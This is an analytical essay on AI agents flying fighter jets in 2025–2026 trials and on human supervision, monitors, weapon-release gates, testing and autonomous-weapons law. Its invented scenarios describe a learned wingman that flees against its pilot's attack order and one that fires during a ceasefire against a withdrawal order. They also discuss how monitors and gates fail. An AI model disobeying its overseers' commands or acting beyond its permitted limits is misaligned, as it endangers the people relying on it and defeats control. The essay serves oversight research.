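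Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, with more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of flying. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and when to shoot, so its tactics were learned. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, concluded from the flights that "it is not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent, as quoted in TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. He may be right, but Saab sells the aircraft and has an interest in that conclusion, and he gave no scores to support it.

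In autumn 2026 Saab disclosed that it had also built its own agents and been testing them on the Gripen E for about two years. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that their tasks included keeping opponents out of an area and assessing battle damage. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that customers now had to find a way to absorb them, which he thought might take months or a few years.

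The latest report, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (11 November 2026), states that one of these agents flew the Gripen E by itself in scenarios beyond visual range. Saab, which trained its agents for millions of flight hours in simulation, considers this ability validated in real flight. However, the report doesn't describe the opponents or give results, so "validated" may mean only that the agent manoeuvred as intended.

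### VENOM and ordinary F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, but for the VENOM programme the Air Force and DARPA modified several ordinary F-16s so that an AI agent can fly them. According to DARPA (2026), the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control, and the aircraft's core software is unchanged. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that test pilots began flying the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that the equipment worked, and that an agent took control about a month later while pilots in the cockpit monitored it.

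DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the agent or any simulated fight in these flights, so they provide evidence that the installation works but little evidence about tactics. More aircraft should make better tests possible, because researchers can fly several agents together or run the same agent on different aircraft. DARPA intends to use them for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on a side. General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents perform and how far people can trust them.

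### The uncrewed Fury

Anduril's FQ-44A Fury is one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly and fight alongside piloted ones. By September 2026 it had flown with F-35s, though Newdick (2026) notes in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork between the two.

In early October, an F-22 pilot took a step in that direction by taking control of a Fury in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, describes the test, which the Air Force announced, as a demonstration of tactical control from the air. The pilot gave the Fury "high-level directives" and the aircraft flew itself, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

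Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew more than one of these aircraft in formation on 26 October, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two aircraft flew at a test range in Nevada. They also carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range, a first for the programme according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

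According to an automatically generated summary published with the Greek article, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not have to guide the aircraft continuously. The summary also mentions a common software architecture that lets the Air Force install different companies' AI on different aircraft. Such an architecture would make it easier to replace a bad agent, but the BVR Sim experiment showed that good tactics can fail when the low-level controller doesn't suit the aircraft.

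It is unclear how much of the Furies' behaviour was learned. Two aircraft would also appear coordinated if they followed rules written by a programmer for holding formation, dividing up targets and turning away after a shot. "AI" in an announcement may mean a trained network, conventional rules or a mixture of the two.

### Who gave the orders

The public evidence on these flights can be compared with the Swiss design by looking at what each agent decided and who, if anyone, stood above it:

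| Flights | What the agent did | Learned? | Orders and oversight | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | steered in dogfights | yes | safety pilot on board | simulated, then a crewed F-16 |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | chose manoeuvres and when to shoot | yes | pilot fired; safety pilot on board | crewed Gripen D |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, reported 2026 | flew combat scenarios beyond visual range | yes, with a mix of methods | not described | not described |
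| VENOM F-16, 2026 | controlled the flight | not specified | pilot on board could switch it off | none described |
| Fury with F-22, October 2026 | carried out directives | unclear | F-22 pilot | unclear |
| Two Furies, October 2026 | flew in formation and used tactics together | unclear | reportedly an operator on the ground | unclear |

In a dogfight, steering and tactics are almost the same thing, because the next turn decides who gets behind whom. They are easier to separate beyond visual range, where an agent can decide to approach, shoot and turn away while conventional flight software moves the control surfaces. Saab's Gripen E probably works this way, since its architecture separates mission software from the functions needed to keep the aircraft in the air. With this separation, a bad tactical decision can still lose the fight but is less likely to make the aircraft uncontrollable.

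None of these reports describes a learned commander choosing between learned policies in a real aircraft. Any commander they describe is a person, as DARPA intended from the start. In 2020, DARPA hoped that an agent would handle the dogfight while the pilot supervised several aircraft as a "battle manager".

A human commander still faces the problem that the Swiss researchers noticed. If an F-22 pilot tells an uncrewed aircraft to attack and it turns away, the pilot has to work out whether it is dodging a missile, preparing another approach or making a mistake. Beyond visual range, the pilot must judge this from a display, possibly while also fighting. Unlike a commander network, though, the pilot can ask for an explanation afterwards and get the software changed.

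### The gap between simulator and aircraft

Lockheed Martin's team encountered a small version of the simulation-to-reality gap before any agent had flown a real aircraft. When the researchers moved their networks to a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently. The agent acts 50 times a second and each action affects the next observation, so the simulated F-16 soon followed a different path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss.

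The team dealt with this by training the policies with observations cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. This worked for rounding errors because the researchers could run both processors side by side. In a real aircraft, the errors come from gusts, sensor noise, delays and inaccuracies in the flight model, and are much larger than one part in a million.

A trained policy can cope with some of this because it keeps observing and correcting. If the real aircraft turned one degree per second more slowly than the simulated one, its nose would be 10 degrees off after ten seconds of a fixed manoeuvre, far outside AlphaDogfight's one-degree margin. A policy that corrects for the error would keep turning until the aircraft pointed at the opponent, but it would get there late. In an even dogfight, the opponent may then shoot first, even if the aircraft is flying well.

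The X-62A programme offers the best public evidence of a gap between simulation and real flight, but hardly any evidence of its size. After the first flights, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the team had found no major issues but "did encounter some differences" from the simulated results. He considered this normal. The announcement doesn't mention whether the agents turned more slowly, aimed less steadily or chose different manoeuvres.

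Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. That count is a poor measure of how inaccurate the simulator was. A neural network is mostly a large file of numbers, so a team can retrain it completely without changing any code. The changed lines may have been in the software that connects the agent to the aircraft or keeps it within safe limits, and some probably added features the team had already planned.

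The speed of revision may be more important. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety trip system with letting engineers update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. This helps them find and fix errors, but it also means that the agent changed between December 2022 and September 2023, so the 21 flights didn't all test the same system.

Lockheed Martin's team planned to prepare its policy for the gap by training with imperfect information and varying the simulator at random, for example by making the aircraft slightly heavier in one fight and slower to respond in the next. A policy that wins in all these versions is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. The team also planned to fly the policy on small aircraft first. The DARPA programme skipped that stage because it had the X-62A, and Hefron estimated that this saved a year or more.

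More simulation of the same kind won't close the gap, because it won't correct mistakes in the simulator, such as a missile that flies too slowly. According to AIN, a new Swedish computing centre lets Saab run a one-hour flight a billion times in the time its older computers took to run it 1,200 times. This should help an agent to meet rare situations and practise against many opponents.

To measure the gap between simulation and real flight, a test team could start a real fight and a simulated one from the same positions, with the same agent and opponent tactics, and compare how long each aircraft takes to reach a firing position. Repeating this many times would separate a consistent difference from ordinary variation. Repeating it with other agents would show whether they rank the same in both settings. If agent A beats agent B in the simulator but loses to it in the air, simulated win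 rates like those in the Swiss studies are a poor guide to which design to build.

### Flying safely and fighting well

The safety team counts a test flight as a success if the aircraft stays within its limits, keeps its distance from other aircraft and gives back control when asked. An agent could do all this and still lose every fight. It could even look safer than one that fights well, because an aircraft that stays far from its opponent rarely comes close to a collision.

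The statement that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI therefore concerns only the first kind of success, and only in the dogfights. Avoiding a shutdown there is a real achievement, since a neural network was steering one of two jets as they passed nose to nose. But even if the statement applied to all 21 flights, that would be too few to rule out occasional faults. A fault that forces the pilot to take over on one flight in 20, on average, has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 21 flights.

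How well an agent decides depends on the opponent. In the X-62A and Gripen E trials, the human opponents were colleagues in a planned test. An enemy would look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. If Lockheed Martin's agent had flown in a real war, pilots might have learned that it breaks off at 800 feet and planned their attacks around that. The agents described here apparently don't learn during a fight, so such a weakness would last until engineers found it and retrained the network.

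A fair test would keep one version of the agent unchanged and let several pilots fight it repeatedly, discuss what they saw and come back with new tactics. Results that held up after the pilots had adapted would be good evidence. The test would need many fights, because even 60 wins out of 100 would only just show that the agent is better than even, with a 95 per cent margin of error of almost 10 points. The same pilots should also fight each other and a conventional program from the same starting positions, to show whether learning adds anything.

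### What the announcements leave out

Most public information about these flights comes from the organisations that carried them out, and they choose when to report. Seven months passed between the first X-62A dogfights and their announcement. Saab's own agents flew for about two years before the company revealed them, so the Centaur flights of 2025 probably weren't the first time an AI agent flew the Gripen E. Other programmes may have flown without announcing it.

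The announcements also omit the most useful numbers for judging an agent: how many fights it flew, how many it won, and how often it did something unexpected. The Air Force did not say in its statement about the X-62A whether a pilot took over at other times, or whether the automatic safety system ever stopped an agent. For the Furies, which have no pilot on board, the comparable figure would be how often an operator had to cancel a directive or bring the aircraft home early.

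Because of these gaps, we can't conclude either that the agents failed or that the tests went smoothly. A military has good reasons to hide how its aircraft fight, and an enemy could use a list of an agent's errors to beat it. If an agent turned away from a fight during a trial, a classified report might have called it a fault, called it a sensible retreat or left it out, and the public announcement could read the same in each case.

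## Human supervision, testing and the rules on autonomous weapons

Suppose an uncrewed jet flies as wingman to a crewed fighter. An opponent is 6 kilometres behind the fighter and gaining on it at 200 metres per second. The opponent's cannon reaches 2 kilometres, so it can open fire in 20 seconds. The fighter's pilot has ordered the wingman to attack, but the wingman, which is pointed at the opponent, turns away.

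This case is invented but plausible. Aircraft in the Swiss simulations sometimes fled when commanded to attack, and in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an uncrewed Fury in flight.

### What the pilot sees and how long there is to act

A good display would show the pilot the wingman's position, heading and current command. Here the command is still "attack", so the wingman's own commander policy has not ordered an escape. The turn may still be either a sensible manoeuvre or a mistake.

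The pilot has less than 20 seconds to work out which it is. A wingman that turns at 5 degrees per second, like the agile Swiss aircraft, needs as long to turn back as it spent turning away, so a recall has to take effect within the first ten seconds. If the pilot needs four seconds to decide and send the order, they have to recognise the problem within six seconds, when the wingman has turned only 30 degrees. Aircraft make turns like that all the time in a dogfight. The pilot would have even less time in practice, because this estimate ignores the distance the wingman covers and the time it needs to aim.

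Supervision gets harder with more wingmen. DARPA expects its current flights to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. A pilot who checks four wingmen one after another, for two seconds each, can notice the start of a turn up to six seconds late, which is the entire allowance.

Ordering the attack again would help if the first order had arrived late or the commander policy had switched to escape, but not if the fault lay in the fight policy. In the two-dimensional Swiss system, repeating an attack command against the same opponent changes none of the fight policy's inputs, so it does not affect how the network behaves.

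A different command is more likely to work. Naming another opponent would change the inputs, though it might send the wingman after the wrong aircraft. The three-dimensional system has a separate engage policy, which may not have the same fault as the attack policy. The safest fallback is probably a conventional autopilot that accepts a heading, because it bypasses the learned policies.

The pilot's order also has to stay in force. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a command lasts at most 15 low-level steps, or 0.15 seconds at the stated step length. The commander policy would choose commands about 27 times in the four seconds the pilot takes to react. Unless engineers give human orders priority, the policy could replace the pilot's order 0.15 seconds after it arrives.

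With so little time, the pilot's best response may be to stop relying on the wingman and break away from the opponent. The pilot can do this without a radio link and without knowing why the wingman turned.

### Measuring whether pilots trust the aircraft

How quickly pilots notice a problem depends partly on how much they trust the wingman. DARPA made trust a research goal of its ACE programme, and in 2021 it described an experiment at the University of Iowa. Pilots rode in the rear seat of an L-29 jet trainer while sensors recorded their physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as an AI program directed, which made it seem to the pilots in the rear that the AI was flying.

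The design is clever because it exposes pilots to an AI's manoeuvres in a real jet without giving the AI control of it. But DARPA's announcement gave neither the number of pilots nor any results. The measure is also hard to interpret, since a sharp turn strains the body whether or not the pilot trusts whoever is flying.

Pilots' behavior would be better evidence. An experimenter could give them a second task, such as directing other aircraft, and count how often they look up from it to check the AI. The experimenter would also have to vary how reliable the AI is, because high trust is not by itself a good result. If pilots check a wingman that abandons one fight in ten no more often than one that never does, they trust the less reliable one too much.

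The VENOM flights of 2026 don't fill this gap, because DARPA's announcement has no figures on how well the pilots supervised. DARPA calls the flights "human-on-the-loop" experiments, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The pilots' task was also easier than the one in the wingman case. A pilot in the aircraft feels a turn begin and can take control with a switch, whereas the pilot of another aircraft has to notice the turn on a display or through the canopy.

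No published experiment appears to have measured how quickly fighter pilots notice that an AI wingman is retreating without orders, or how often they mistake a sensible manoeuvre for such a retreat. The four seconds assumed above are therefore a guess.

### The wingman that fires while withdrawing

Suppose a ceasefire has just begun and the pilot orders the wingman to withdraw. As the wingman turns for home, an opposing aircraft crosses in front of it, and the wingman shoots the aircraft down.

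The three-dimensional Swiss design makes this plausible, because its defend policy can shoot, as the earlier escape policy could, and loses only 0.1 points per shot against 5 if the aircraft is destroyed. Suppose a shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the opponent, and the opponent would otherwise destroy the aircraft with probability p. Ignoring discounting, firing pays when

0.8 × 5 × p > 0.1

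This is true whenever p is above 2.5 per cent, so the policy has an incentive to shoot at an opponent that poses only a slight danger.

It also cannot take the ceasefire into account, because it observes only its own aircraft and the nearest enemy. The low-level policies trained in duels, where the only other aircraft was always an opponent, so nothing in that training would have taught them to hold fire when a friendly aircraft or an airliner was in the way.

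A supervisor can't stop this shot once the wingman turns, so any safeguard has to be in place before then. In that simulator, 0.03 seconds in the cannon's cone is almost certainly fatal, and even a half-second burst would be over before most people could react.

### Limits outside the learned policy

The usual engineering solution is to put a simple program between the neural network and the aircraft. The program passes on the network's request to fire only if certain conditions hold. For example, it could require that the current command permits firing, that the pilot has designated the target and that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire.

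Such a gate can give a guarantee because engineers can check a few written rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. If the gate works and the command is "withdraw", the cannon won't fire, whatever the network has learned. The guarantee still depends on the information the gate receives. It can't identify an airliner that the sensors have labelled as a fighter, or enforce a withdrawal order that jamming has blocked.

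Engineers could deal with jamming by making the permission to fire expire unless the pilot keeps renewing it. A wingman that lost contact would then stop shooting after a few seconds. This would be right during a ceasefire but could be disastrous in the first case, where the crewed fighter needs protection and the opponent may be causing the jamming. Somebody has to decide in advance whether an unwanted shot or an unprotected pilot would be worse on a given mission.

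Limits on movement need a larger margin than limits on weapons, because an aircraft needs distance to turn. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary at 900 knots, with a turning radius of 5.3 kilometres, will cross it unless the program takes over at least 5.3 kilometres before the boundary.

A program can block an aircraft from firing after a withdrawal order, but it's much harder to write a limit that makes an aircraft fight. A program could force the wingman to stay within 3 kilometres of the crewed fighter, but the wingman might then fly alongside and do nothing useful, or have to fly through the path of a missile to obey. Protecting the pilot takes good decisions, which is why the designers used a learned policy.

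### Monitors that compare the order with the behaviour

A monitor checks whether an agent's behaviour matches its command. If it doesn't, the monitor alerts the pilot or switches to a backup controller. For the wingman, it might raise an alarm when the command is to attack but the aircraft's nose has pointed more than 90 degrees away from the target for five seconds.

That rule would be too slow here. The wingman takes 18 seconds to turn 90 degrees, so the alarm would sound after 23 seconds, three seconds after the opponent could open fire. An alarm set at 30 degrees would sound just in time for a recall, but it would also sound during many ordinary manoeuvres.

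When real faults are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor seems accurate. Suppose that out of 1,000 attack orders, 10 lead to a mistaken retreat and 200 to a sound manoeuvre that starts in a similar way. A monitor that detects 9 of the 10 mistakes and wrongly flags 20 of the 200 sound manoeuvres raises 29 alarms, of which 20 are false. Pilots may learn to ignore it. If the monitor recalls the wingman automatically, it will spoil 20 sound manoeuvres while correcting 9 mistakes.

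A monitor that receives correct data can be guaranteed to report a certain pattern of movement, but that pattern may not be a fault. An imperfect alarm may still be worth having if it only warns the pilot, because a pilot who knows that the wingman is leaving can at least look for a way out.

### How many lopsided fights to test

Selmonaj and colleagues suspected that their aircraft fled because of too little training in lopsided fights, so those are the obvious place to test. Simulated fights are cheap, and the number required is easy to calculate. If an aircraft abandons a fraction p of its fights, the chance of seeing no such retreat in n independent fights is

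(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers can rule out a given rate with 95 per cent confidence once this falls below 0.05:

| Rate to rule out | Fights needed without a single retreat |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

With 1,000 fights in each Swiss evaluation, the researchers could therefore have learned whether uncommanded fleeing happened in more than one fight in 100 just by counting it. Testing every match-up from one against one to five against five would take 25 × 299, or 7,475, fights, which is a modest number for a lightweight simulator.

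The X-62A made 21 test flights in about ten months. At that rate, 299 real fights would take about 12 years, assuming one fight per flight. Evidence about rare retreats therefore has to come mostly from simulation, with enough real flights to check that the simulator predicts the aircraft's behaviour.

These numbers also hold only if the test fights resemble real ones. A fault that appears once in 1,000 random fights could appear every time against an enemy who has learned to provoke it. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, so each new version needs new tests. Updates within hours, as on the X-62A, leave little time for thousands of checks.

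### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also covers operator-supervised weapons, which are autonomous but let a person stop an engagement.

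Just Security, an online law and policy forum, warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse these categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights. The wingman, for example, seems semi-autonomous when the pilot tells it to attack a particular aircraft, but when it fires at whichever enemy is nearest while withdrawing, nobody has selected the target. Besides preventing accidents, a gate that allows shots only at designated aircraft could therefore determine which category the wingman belongs to.

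The category matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones are exempt. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement in advance, for instance when deciding where to send the aircraft and what it may attack, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

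The directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. This is a sensible safeguard against weapons that continue out of control, but it has an odd result for the wingman, which can satisfy the rule by abandoning its target.

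The directive's safeguards are mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. The shot during the ceasefire is a clear example, but the retreat doesn't qualify because the wingman used no force. Testers should still catch the retreat as a failure to work as expected, but safety reviewers who checked only for unintended engagements could pass an aircraft that regularly abandons its pilot.

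Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the policy also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

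The memorandum mostly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but its definitions apply well to the wingman. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A pilot who can watch the wingman leave but can't bring it back lacks the second ability. "Robustness" means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, so tests in lopsided fights would fall under it. The memorandum also orders that standard methods for testing AI in national security be set within 120 days, though it allows officials to keep them from the public.

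Such methods could fill a gap. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense for hierarchical agents, because a commander policy and a fight policy may each pass their own tests and still fail when combined.

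Congress's defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

### The talks in Geneva

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and that opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate.

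Instead, the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the middle of the conference.

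The experts already have a good deal of text to work with. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It isn't binding, and the group agreed on its wording only provisionally. Several of its provisions bear directly on the wingman:

- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself.
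- Operators should be able to deactivate the system in time, or it should deactivate itself.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- States should test systems in realistic simulations, train their operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does without enough scrutiny.

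The limits on targets, area and duration would help with the ceasefire. If permission to attack ends when the ceasefire begins, and a gate enforces that limit, the wingman can't fire. Deactivating the wingman would have prevented that shot only if it took effect before the wingman fired, and it would make the retreat worse because a deactivated wingman can't protect anyone.

The provision on mission parameters is harder to apply. The Swiss networks stop learning once training ends, so they comply with the part about learning. It is less clear whether a system changes its mission or carries it out when a commander policy switches an aircraft from attack to escape. A negotiator would probably say that the mission includes such choices, as long as the targets and area stay the same. Under that reading, the text allows the machine to choose between fighting and fleeing.

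A later draft from July 2026 is stricter about testing. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, along with testing in realistic and variable environments. Tests in lopsided fights would be a natural way to meet the testing requirement. Explainability would be harder to achieve, because the Swiss researchers offered only an untested suggestion for why their aircraft fled.

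### The case for supervised autonomy

Militaries want these systems partly because a remote pilot reacts too slowly for a dogfight and loses control of the aircraft once the enemy jams the link. An uncrewed aircraft can also take risks without endangering a pilot. The White House memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that rival countries are developing autonomous systems anyway.

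The strongest version of this argument compares the wingman with the realistic alternative, which may be no wingman at all. Take some invented figures. A pilot flying alone has a 20 per cent chance of being shot down in a certain kind of fight, which a loyal wingman reduces to 10 per cent. If the wingman deserts halfway through, the risk is 40 per cent, because the pilot has flown as though it would stay. With a wingman that deserts in 2 per cent of fights, the overall risk is

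0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 10.6%

The pilot is still far better off with the wingman than alone. The wingman would have to flee without orders in a third of its fights before it stopped being worth having. Uncommanded fleeing is therefore no reason to reject the technology if it happens only occasionally, but nobody has published how often it does.

The promise of fewer losses also depends on how the designers set the rewards. The two-dimensional Swiss fight policy receives no penalty when an opponent destroys a friendly aircraft, which teaches each aircraft to protect itself. A wingman meant to protect a person should have nearly the opposite priorities. Its training should impose a large penalty for the loss of the crewed aircraft and a small one for its own loss, particularly if the air force buys uncrewed aircraft because they are expendable.

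Supervised autonomy does less well in the ceasefire case. The wingman is useful because it acts quickly, but that speed also makes its mistakes impossible to stop. The argument for supervised autonomy therefore holds only if the pilot controls weapon release through a gate that the learned policy can't bypass.

### The case for binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the states that want a treaty base their positions on what people can foresee, because a commander can judge whether an attack is lawful only by anticipating what the weapon will do. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants effective supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and situations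 of use.

These proposals would probably restrict a robotic wingman rather than ban it. The Red Cross wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status doesn't change. An enemy fighter fits that description, unlike a civilian airliner carrying soldiers, which may be carrying only civilians an hour later. Fighters have people inside, but the proposed ban covers weapons triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person.

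The ban on unpredictable weapons is a bigger obstacle. An aircraft that sometimes flees for unknown reasons is unpredictable in the ordinary sense, and the phrase "functioning and effects" seems broad enough to cover it. But the law of war protects people from attacks, and a fleeing aircraft attacks no one. A treaty would be an odd way to protect a pilot from an unreliable wingman, and air forces have strong reasons to fix that fault without one.

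The ceasefire case supports the Red Cross's position much more strongly. Nobody can intervene during the shot, so the protection has to come from limits that people set in advance. A binding treaty would make states build in those limits even when they lose an advantage by doing so. For example, a permission to fire that expires would put a state at a disadvantage if jamming blocked its renewal.

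Opponents of a treaty reply that the law already applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and the experts' draft says the same. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use where the distinction matters. According to the chair of the Geneva talks, the counterargument is that the law places obligations on states and individuals rather than machines, which some states see as a gap in accountability (Al-Monitor, 2026). I find the opponents' reply convincing on whether the ceasefire shot would be lawful, but not on how to prevent it. An engineer can't work out from a general duty to take precautions whether the permission to fire should expire after five seconds or five hours.

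### Is supervision possible at combat speed?

A more radical objection is that human supervision of a dogfight is mostly nominal. If the pilot can't tell a mistake from a manoeuvre until it's too late, their presence only changes who gets blamed. The Red Cross raised a version of this concern when it called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" and added that the design must allow meaningful and timely intervention (ICRC, 2019).

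Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes from this that human input at earlier stages can't replace control during use, and that designers may have to make systems run at human speed. An aircraft running at human speed would lose a cannon fight, because if it waited four seconds for approval once its nose reached the target, it would rarely still be pointing at the target when approval came.

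The objection is correct about the ceasefire shot but too pessimistic about the retreat. The pilot has only six seconds to spot a suspicious turn, but that time grows with distance. If the opponent were 16 kilometres behind instead of 6, with the same closing speed and cannon range, the pilot would have 70 seconds before the opponent could fire. A recall could then take effect as late as 35 seconds after the wingman began to turn, when it would be much clearer what the wingman was doing.

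A reasonable division of labour would follow these time scales. People can decide whether to enter a fight, which aircraft are legitimate targets and when to withdraw. They can sometimes correct a wingman that leaves. They can't supervise individual shots in a dogfight, so a policy that relies on a pilot to do so has no real safeguard for those shots. Long-range combat is therefore better suited to supervision than the close combat in the Swiss studies, as long as the pilot has a working link and isn't too busy fighting.

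### A software commander can't take responsibility

The word "commander" suggests that somebody is already in charge of the aircraft. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates under his or her effective control commit. The commander must have known, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

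A commander policy meets none of these conditions in the relevant sense. It receives a few dozen numbers about positions and speeds, which do not amount to knowledge of a crime. It can't investigate a subordinate or refer a case to a court, and it doesn't control how the aircraft flies or when it shoots. A court could not punish it either, because switching off or retraining a network is a repair.

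The low-level policy isn't a subordinate in the legal sense either. Article 28 assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which courts attribute to people. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to convict the human pilot as the wingman's superior. It would be more promising to examine the pilot's own conduct, since an officer who sends out an aircraft knowing that it fires on anyone in its path may be directly responsible for that decision.

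Both the US memorandum and the Geneva draft keep responsibility with people. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a network can't be part of it. The draft says that states and individuals can't transfer responsibility to machines, and it calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

This principle is clear but can be unfair in practice. After the ceasefire shot, investigators would naturally turn to the pilot, who gave the last order, even though that order was to withdraw and the pilot had no way to stop the shot. More of the responsibility may lie with the people who left the cannon available to the defend policy, approved the aircraft without testing withdrawals, or sent it on the mission despite knowing about the fault. If the testers had seen such shots and left them out of their report, the officer who approved the aircraft may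 have had no way of knowing about them.

A learned wingman's retreat will usually involve no crime, but someone may have died because of it. A human wingman who abandoned another pilot would have to explain the decision and might face a court martial. For a learned wingman, the inquiry would concern the people who chose the reward, the test scenarios and the acceptable failure rate. Investigators would need a record of the pilot's orders, the commander policy's choices, the sensor data and the exact version of each network, so that engineers could replay the fight and see whether the wingman would turn away again.
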